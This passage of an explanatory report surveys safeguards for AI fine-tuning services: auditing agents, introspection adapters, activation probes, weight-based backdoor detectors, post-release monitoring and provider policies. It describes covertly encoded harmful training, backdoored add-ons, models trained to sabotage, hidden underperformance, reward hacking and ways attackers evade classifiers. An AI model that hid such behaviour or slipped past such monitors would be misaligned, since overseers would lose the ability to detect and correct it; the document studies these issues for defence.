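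It's also debatable whether the false positives in Egler and colleagues' study are mistakes. The protein job had a harmless purpose, but in one audit the tuned model answered questions about harmful uses of proteins that the base model had refused. The model tuned on Kashmiri texts responded to some dangerous requests in that language, although its answers were mostly incoherent. The researchers labelled these jobs by the purpose of the data, while the agent also scored the safety of the resulting model.

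A provider needs to judge both the customer's apparent purpose and the model's safety, because the right response depends on both. If a customer seems to want a harmful model, the provider may refuse the job. If an honest customer's training has weakened the model's refusals, the provider can repair the model and let the customer use it. A single risk score can't distinguish these cases, so it would make sense to have the agent score purpose and safety separately.

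### Eleven true alarms and a hundred false ones

Harmful jobs made up most of the study's sample but are probably rare among real customers. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful. The agent with all its tools would flag

20 × 0.562 ≈ 11 harmful jobs

9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless jobs

Only about one alarm in ten would be correct, and nine harmful jobs would get through. If the actual false positive rate were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and 12 correct ones.

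The figure of 20 harmful jobs is an assumption, since providers don't publish how many they receive. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, a little over half of the alarms would be correct, but if only two were, about 1 in 100 would be. A check that performs well in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless jobs can therefore be nearly useless for automatically rejecting customers.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% for half of the alarms in the original example to be correct. A provider would need to test about 2,700 different harmless jobs with no false alarms to show that its rate is that low. An outside team could hardly afford to train that many models, but a large provider has enough past jobs to try, if its privacy terms allow it.

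A more practical approach is to repeat the audit only for jobs that the first one flags. Pooling ten audits for each of the 111 flagged jobs would cost about $1,200 extra, compared with $110,000 for pooling on all 10,000. This wouldn't catch the harmful jobs that the first audit missed. Staff could then examine the jobs that were still flagged, although people miss things too. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which some teams failed to find a model's hidden biases after tens of hours.

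Egler and colleagues failed to distract the agent with irrelevant material, but they expect a skilled attacker could. They also say attackers can still often evade it, since its detection rates are about 50%.

### Asking the model what it learned

Some newer methods don't need the customer's training file. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of models fine-tuned from the same base, each with a known behaviour. They trained a single LoRA add-on so that each model, with the add-on attached, would describe its own behaviour correctly. A provider can attach the add-on to a customer's new model and ask the model what it learned from fine-tuning.

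The test closest to a fine-tuning service used the add-on on nine models with covertly encoded harmful training, a kind new to the add-on. Another model reduced the answers to five likely behaviours. One of the five was correct in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The descriptions covered the models' compliance with harmful requests but never the encoding.

This result can't be compared directly with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the test included no harmless jobs and allowed the method five guesses. Shenoy and colleagues say the method has a high false positive rate, since models without any of the trained behaviours tend to report one anyway. In a separate test for hidden underperformance, the add-on reported the problem in 33.0% of answers from models that had it and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not. A provider that acted on every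 such report would accuse many innocent customers.

On the 56 AuditBench models, an agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool, so the true advantage may be very small. The add-on takes few resources to use once it exists, but a provider would have to create hundreds of training models to build it, and probably repeat much of the work for each new base model.

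*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial at Anthropic in which a person and an AI agent audited models together. They identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so catching them was easier than catching covert fine-tuning would be. Two harmless models also provide even less evidence about false alarms than five would.

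### Monitoring internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain signs of harmful training that don't appear in its answers. The simplest monitor is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activity at one layer to predict whether a request is harmful. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some tuned on harmless data and some on covertly encoded harmful data. They tested it on seven kinds of encoding, three of which were not in its training data, and compared it with three other monitors. The table gives each monitor's worst result.

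| Monitor | Worst accuracy, harmful jobs | Worst accuracy, harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 65.9% |
| Separate large model reading the request | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| Tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The probe did best by a wide margin, but it was trained on examples of encoded requests. When the researchers trained it only on ordinary text, it generalised poorly to the encodings. They didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. It also checks requests while customers are using the model, so a provider can't use it to decide beforehand whether to release a tuned model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) uses a related method to detect when a tuned model is exploiting flaws in how it is scored, and reports that the method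 works on add-ons that were not in the monitor's training data.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) checks the whole model before release. The method runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the base and tuned models and subtracts one model's activity at a middle layer from the other's. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to discard the features of this difference that mostly reflect style. The score is the squared size of what remains, averaged over the prompts. A provider would flag a model whose score is well above those of harmless tuned models.

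In tests on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, the score almost perfectly separated models trained on harmless medical advice from those trained with 1% harmful advice (AUROC 1.000). A method based on the models' answers did not detect the harmful training until the harmful share reached 7.5%. The separation was almost as large at 1% as at 20%, although one would expect twenty times as much harmful data to change the model more. The score may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

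The result was also weaker under conditions closer to a commercial service. On a 1.7-billion-weight model, the AUROC was about 0.82 with 5% harmful data. When Parekh trained the Qwen model with a very small LoRA add-on, the AUROC was between 0.815 and 0.862. Parekh argues that such an add-on also limits how much harm an attacker can do, but in an experiment described earlier, LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples severely weakened Llama 3.1's refusals. The largest of the four tested models, Gemma-2-2B, is small, and Parekh calls testing models with at least 70 billion weights the most important open problem.

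*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a slower method. The researchers train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so it learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger. They then give both models 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activity still differs. For a model with a hidden reaction to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.776, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.181. Related prompts also rose in the ranking, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. But the method requires a short training run for every model it checks, and someone still has to investigate the suspicious topics it lists.

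Other methods use only the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the difference between the base and tuned models' weights without the training data. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each LoRA add-on to 20 numbers and classifies it without running the model. In tests on models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the classifier separated all the harmless add-ons from the backdoored ones. It must be trained on known backdoors, so it may not recognise a new kind.

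Monitors that read a model's internal activity may not be worth the trouble. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that one such monitor caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which these monitors offered no consistent improvement over methods that only read the text. These objections are weaker for fine-tuning, because the customer's training may have weakened the refusals used as the comparison. They still suggest that a provider should test any internal monitor against a good text-based one on its own customers' fine-tuning jobs before adopting it.

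### The designs side by side

The costs and delays in this table combine reported figures with estimates based on the work each design requires.

| Design | Evidence | What it tends to miss | Cost | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data classifier | Each example in the file | Harm from examples that look harmless | Low | Short, before training | Software reads the whole file |
| Fixed safety test | The tuned model's answers to standard requests | Behaviour that needs other prompts | Low to moderate | 13 minutes in one GPT-4o-mini job | Doesn't need the file |
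| One auditing agent | The file and both models | Nearly half of the harmful jobs tested, even with all tools | About $1 with two tools, more with all | Several minutes with two tools | The agent reads examples and may quote them in its report |
| Ten pooled audits | The file and both models | About half of the harmful jobs tested | At least $11 | At least twice as long as one audit, if the ten run at once | More transcripts contain customer data |
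| Introspection add-on | The tuned model's description of itself | Some covert training, and it often invents behaviour | High to build, low per job | Short | Doesn't need the file, but may reveal what the customer taught the model |
| CANARY | Differences in internal activity before and after tuning | Some harmful training with small add-ons | Low after preparing each base model | Short | Doesn't need the file |
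| Activation matching | Differences from a clean model trained to imitate the tuned one | Behaviour unrelated to any test prompt | A short training run per job | As long as that run | Doesn't need the file |
| Probe during use | Internal activity on each request | Kinds of attack missing from its training | Low per request | None before release | Processes every user's requests |

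## Limits on access and monitoring after release

The auditing agent missed nearly half of the harmful jobs it examined, so some unsafe tuned models will reach customers whatever checks a provider runs beforehand. On a hosted service, the provider can still act after release, because the customer gets only the model's name, not a copy of it, and every question and answer passes through the provider's computers.

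### What a host can still do

The provider can run classifiers on requests and answers and block what they flag. It can keep logs, which may reveal patterns that no single request would, such as one account asking about the same pathogen for a week. It can also ban the account, withdraw the tuned model, or retire the base model and every model customers have tuned from it.

Logs and bans work better against long projects than against single questions. Suppose a classifier recognises only 30% of dangerous requests, and each miss is independent of the others. Someone who asks one dangerous question escapes notice 70% of the time. Someone who asks 20 has a 96% chance of triggering at least three flags, so a provider that bans accounts after three flags would catch nearly all such users even with a fairly poor classifier. But the third flag comes on average with the tenth question, so if the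 provider blocks only the requests it flags, the user has received an average of seven answers by then.

The weak assumption here is that the classifier's misses are independent. If a user writes every question in a form the classifier can't decode, the classifier will miss all 20. This is a bigger worry with tuned models, because the customer can train the model to understand such a form. In Youstra and colleagues' tests on covertly encoded requests, monitors that used only the text did much worse than a probe of the model's internal activity, which a host can run.

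Monitoring also matters when the customer has done nothing wrong. If fine-tuning caused Good Vibes's support assistant to stop refusing some requests, a shopper might discover this before the firm did.

### OpenAI's process for risky requests

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, the company sorts risky requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

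A company can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one of its own users, to each request it sends to OpenAI. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers while it runs further checks, or block the user from its models without affecting the company's other users. It currently restricts identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It can't unblock an identifier, and it asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The identifiers are optional, but a company that leaves them out risks losing access because of a few of its users.

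The guide describes this process under the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". The models that customers could tune through OpenAI's self-serve platform are all older than GPT-5, so the heading, read literally, excludes them. The guide also mentions safety checks on "all fine-tuned models", but for details it links to the 13-category test that OpenAI runs before release.

OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. The warning that Fraser and colleagues received while testing their tuned models suggests that some monitoring did cover such models in practice. But OpenAI has published the subjects, thresholds and steps only for GPT-5, not for tuned models. This gap matters most for biology and chemistry, because the test before release has no category for either.

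### Who keeps the logs

Some business customers insist on zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores neither their requests nor the answers. The provider can still classify each request as it arrives, but it can't search past requests for patterns.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes a compromise in which data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls while Anthropic's safeguards still check for misuse. One reason it gives is that theft of business customers' login credentials is hard to detect without watching traffic for unusual behaviour. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

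The announcement is about Claude in general, but the point about credentials also applies to tuned models. A thief who gets into a customer's account can use the customer's tuned models, including any with weakened refusals.

### When the customer can download the model

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, trains open-weight models on the company's computers and lets customers download the results. The company's *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor customers' use and content but don't require it to. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. Customers normally have 30 days after an agreement ends to export their data and weights, unless the company ended it because of a breach. A banned customer may therefore lose any weights still on the service but keeps those already downloaded.

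After the download, the company can't filter the model's answers, log its use or switch it off, so only legal conditions remain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* covers weights the company releases and any modified versions. It bans uses such as helping to create biological weapons and forbids removing built-in safeguards for prohibited purposes. The company could take legal action over a breach, but it would first have to hear about it, because the model runs on someone else's computer.

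Tinker adds less risk than this might suggest, because a customer who wanted to remove an open-weight model's refusals could download the model and train it elsewhere. Tinker makes that training easier, which matters mainly for people who lack the skill or hardware to do it themselves.

### OpenAI's closing service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. The dates in the table come from the November and August 2026 versions of its retirement schedule.

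| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Only organisations that have used a tuned model in the past 60 days can create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs end for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

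In May, OpenAI told customers that their fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models. For the last four base models, retirement comes eight days after new fine-tuning jobs end. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. The company added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

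Neither the quoted email nor the closure timeline mentions safety as a reason. OpenAI introduces its schedule by saying that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that sentence covers every retirement, including those of image and speech models. OpenAI also announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead and didn't explain the short notice. It promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. These details don't show that safety motivated the January shutdown, let alone the decision in May to close the platform.

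### Who can tune what in December 2026

The other large providers still offer fine-tuning, mostly of smaller, older or open-weight models.

| Service | Models | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, without GPT-4.1 nano | Existing customers with recent use, until 6 January |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, GPT-5, some open-weight models | Customers in general, but only current ones for GPT-4o and only approved ones for GPT-5 |
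| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models, plus gpt-oss and Qwen | Customers in general |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models | Business customers |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Customers who accept the terms |

Microsoft is the main exception to the pattern of older models. Its May 2026 documentation listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview (Microsoft). A post on Microsoft's developer blog, dated 30 May, listed it as "gated GA", meaning general availability for customers Microsoft approves. Microsoft has also supported older models for longer than OpenAI has. davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue to train both models, and that Microsoft would keep tuned models running after their base models retired. A model tuned from GPT-4o on Foundry may therefore outlast one tuned on OpenAI's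 own platform.

KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* lists upcoming retirements from Microsoft's schedule. Ministral-3B, an open-weight model that Foundry customers could tune, retires on 9 December. The list doesn't include the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers could tune. Their absence is consistent with Microsoft's extension, but they may instead have retired earlier.

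Claude is no longer available for tuning on Bedrock. When AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability, Bedrock was the only managed service for tuning any Claude model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku, in one western US region, but no newer Claude model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, however, Claude 3 Haiku entered "Legacy" status, which rules out new tuning jobs, in that region on 10 March and reached end of life there on 10 September. Sawers's statement in May that Bedrock still offered Claude tuning was therefore probably out of date. AWS also retired Meta's Llama 3.2 in July and moved Llama 3.1 and 3.3 to Legacy status on 30 September.

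That leaves Bedrock customers mostly with Amazon's own models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced Nova 2 Lite, a fast, low-cost model for everyday tasks. Customers can run supervised fine-tuning on Bedrock or train all the model's weights on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. In AWS's own tests, reported by VentureBeat, Nova 2 Lite equalled or beat Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 benchmarks. The larger Nova 2 Pro is available in preview to customers of Nova Forge, a programme that lets them customise Amazon's models more deeply. In February 2026, AWS announced reinforcement fine-tuning of gpt-oss and Qwen on Bedrock.

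According to Sawers, Google still offered managed tuning of Gemini in May 2026. Liu and colleagues had used Google's service to tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable than the small models used in most safety experiments.

### Does a tuning service make a closed model open?

Fine-tuning services complicate the debate over whether companies should release their models' weights. One view is that a closed model customers can tune is nearly as easy to alter as a model they can download, so keeping the weights private achieves little. Another is that the provider's monitoring and its choice of weaker models for tuning preserve most of the difference between the two.

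There is good evidence for the first view when a customer's job passes the provider's checks. Training has the same kind of effect on a model's weights whether it runs on the provider's computers or the customer's. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service, lost more of its refusals than Llama 2, tuned on the researchers' own computers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one author's books, Liu and colleagues got them to reproduce long passages from other authors' novels. All eight harmful fine-tuning jobs in Egler and colleagues' study passed OpenAI's checks.

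A fine-tuning API gives customers much less control over a model than they would have with its weights. Someone with the weights can delete those that support refusals, switch off a direction in the model's internal activity, or train for months by any method. A hosted customer can choose only data, a grader and a few settings, and the tuned model must pass a safety test. The most striking result on a hosted model dates from 2023. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini on ordinary data and found that it answered fewer unsafe requests on average than before.

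Providers can block requests and close accounts, but it is harder to judge how much monitoring helps because they don't publish how many harmful uses of tuned models they catch or miss. OpenAI's most detailed process is written for newer models than the ones its customers tune. Microsoft lets some approved customers change the filters on their deployed models.

The argument about weaker models is stronger, but only if "weaker" means weaker than what an attacker could download. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI treated its open-weight model as similar in general ability to o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. Once gpt-oss was available, a malicious customer had little to gain from tuning o4-mini through OpenAI's service, which added a data check, a safety test and possible monitoring. On this evidence, the service added little risk by then, partly because a comparable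 model was already public.

This reasoning fails if a provider opens tuning on a closed model well ahead of the best open-weight ones. Offering GPT-5 tuning on Foundry was a step in that direction, which makes Microsoft's approval of customers an important safeguard there. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and open-weight models have improved since, so its lead may have disappeared. A provider that offers tuning on its current flagship would need much better evidence about its monitoring than any provider has published.

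Hosting's clearest advantage is that the provider can withdraw a model even if it hasn't detected any misuse. Tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working through OpenAI's standard service after 14 January, including any that became unsafe without anyone noticing. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire a model faster over safety concerns. By contrast, nobody can recall the copies of Llama 2 that people have downloaded and tuned since 2023.

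Closing a hosted service could reduce oversight, depending on where the customers go. Customers who switch to prompting an untuned model leave its refusal training intact, but those who download an open-weight model and tune it themselves are no longer subject to the host's checks. According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize thinks that a small group of specialised firms is training models more than ever, on their own hardware, while most developers have moved to improving the prompts and tools around a model. If Voss is right, most of OpenAI's departing customers will probably take the safer route of prompting an untuned model.

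### Who is responsible for a tuned model

Providers' terms place most of the responsibility on the customer. Thinking Machines Lab disclaims all liability to the customer for the creation of tuned models and holds the customer responsible for the legality of the training data. Its usage policy also makes customers who release a product built on the company's own weights responsible for what their users do with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement has no such clause, but OpenAI described tuned models as "entirely under your control" (OpenAI). It also threatens to cut off a whole organisation over repeated violations, which gives customers a strong reason to police their own users.

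A contract settles matters between the provider and the customer. It doesn't generally bind a third party whom the model harms, or a regulator.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a customer who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The customer's duties then cover only the modification, so it would document its own changes and data. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, the customer also takes on heavier duties, including risk assessment and notifying the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to apply the law.

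A common estimate of training computation, in basic arithmetic operations, is

computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. A customer who fine-tunes the model for three epochs on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each trains it on 15 million tokens. That takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is about 330,000 times higher.

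Customers of a closed model usually can't do this calculation, because they don't know how much computation the original training took. For them, the guidelines substitute a third of the Commission's general thresholds, which are 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10²³ if it doesn't. The job in the example would still use only about 1/5,000 of the lower substitute figure.

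Ordinary customers will therefore almost never become model providers, which spares a firm like Good Vibes a lot of paperwork. But the test measures the size of a modification, not its effect. O'Brien and colleagues' long run of biology training brought back part of what their filter had removed, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples would fall even further below the threshold.

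For fine-tuning jobs of this size, the duties attached to the model stay with the original provider. If the model poses systemic risk, that provider has to assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release or use, which plausibly include the risks of a service that lets customers weaken its refusals. The customer may have separate duties under the AI Act for the product built on the tuned model, for instance if it helps decide who gets hired or gets a loan. Those duties depend on the product's intended purpose, so they do not change if a support assistant begins to answer questions about weapons.
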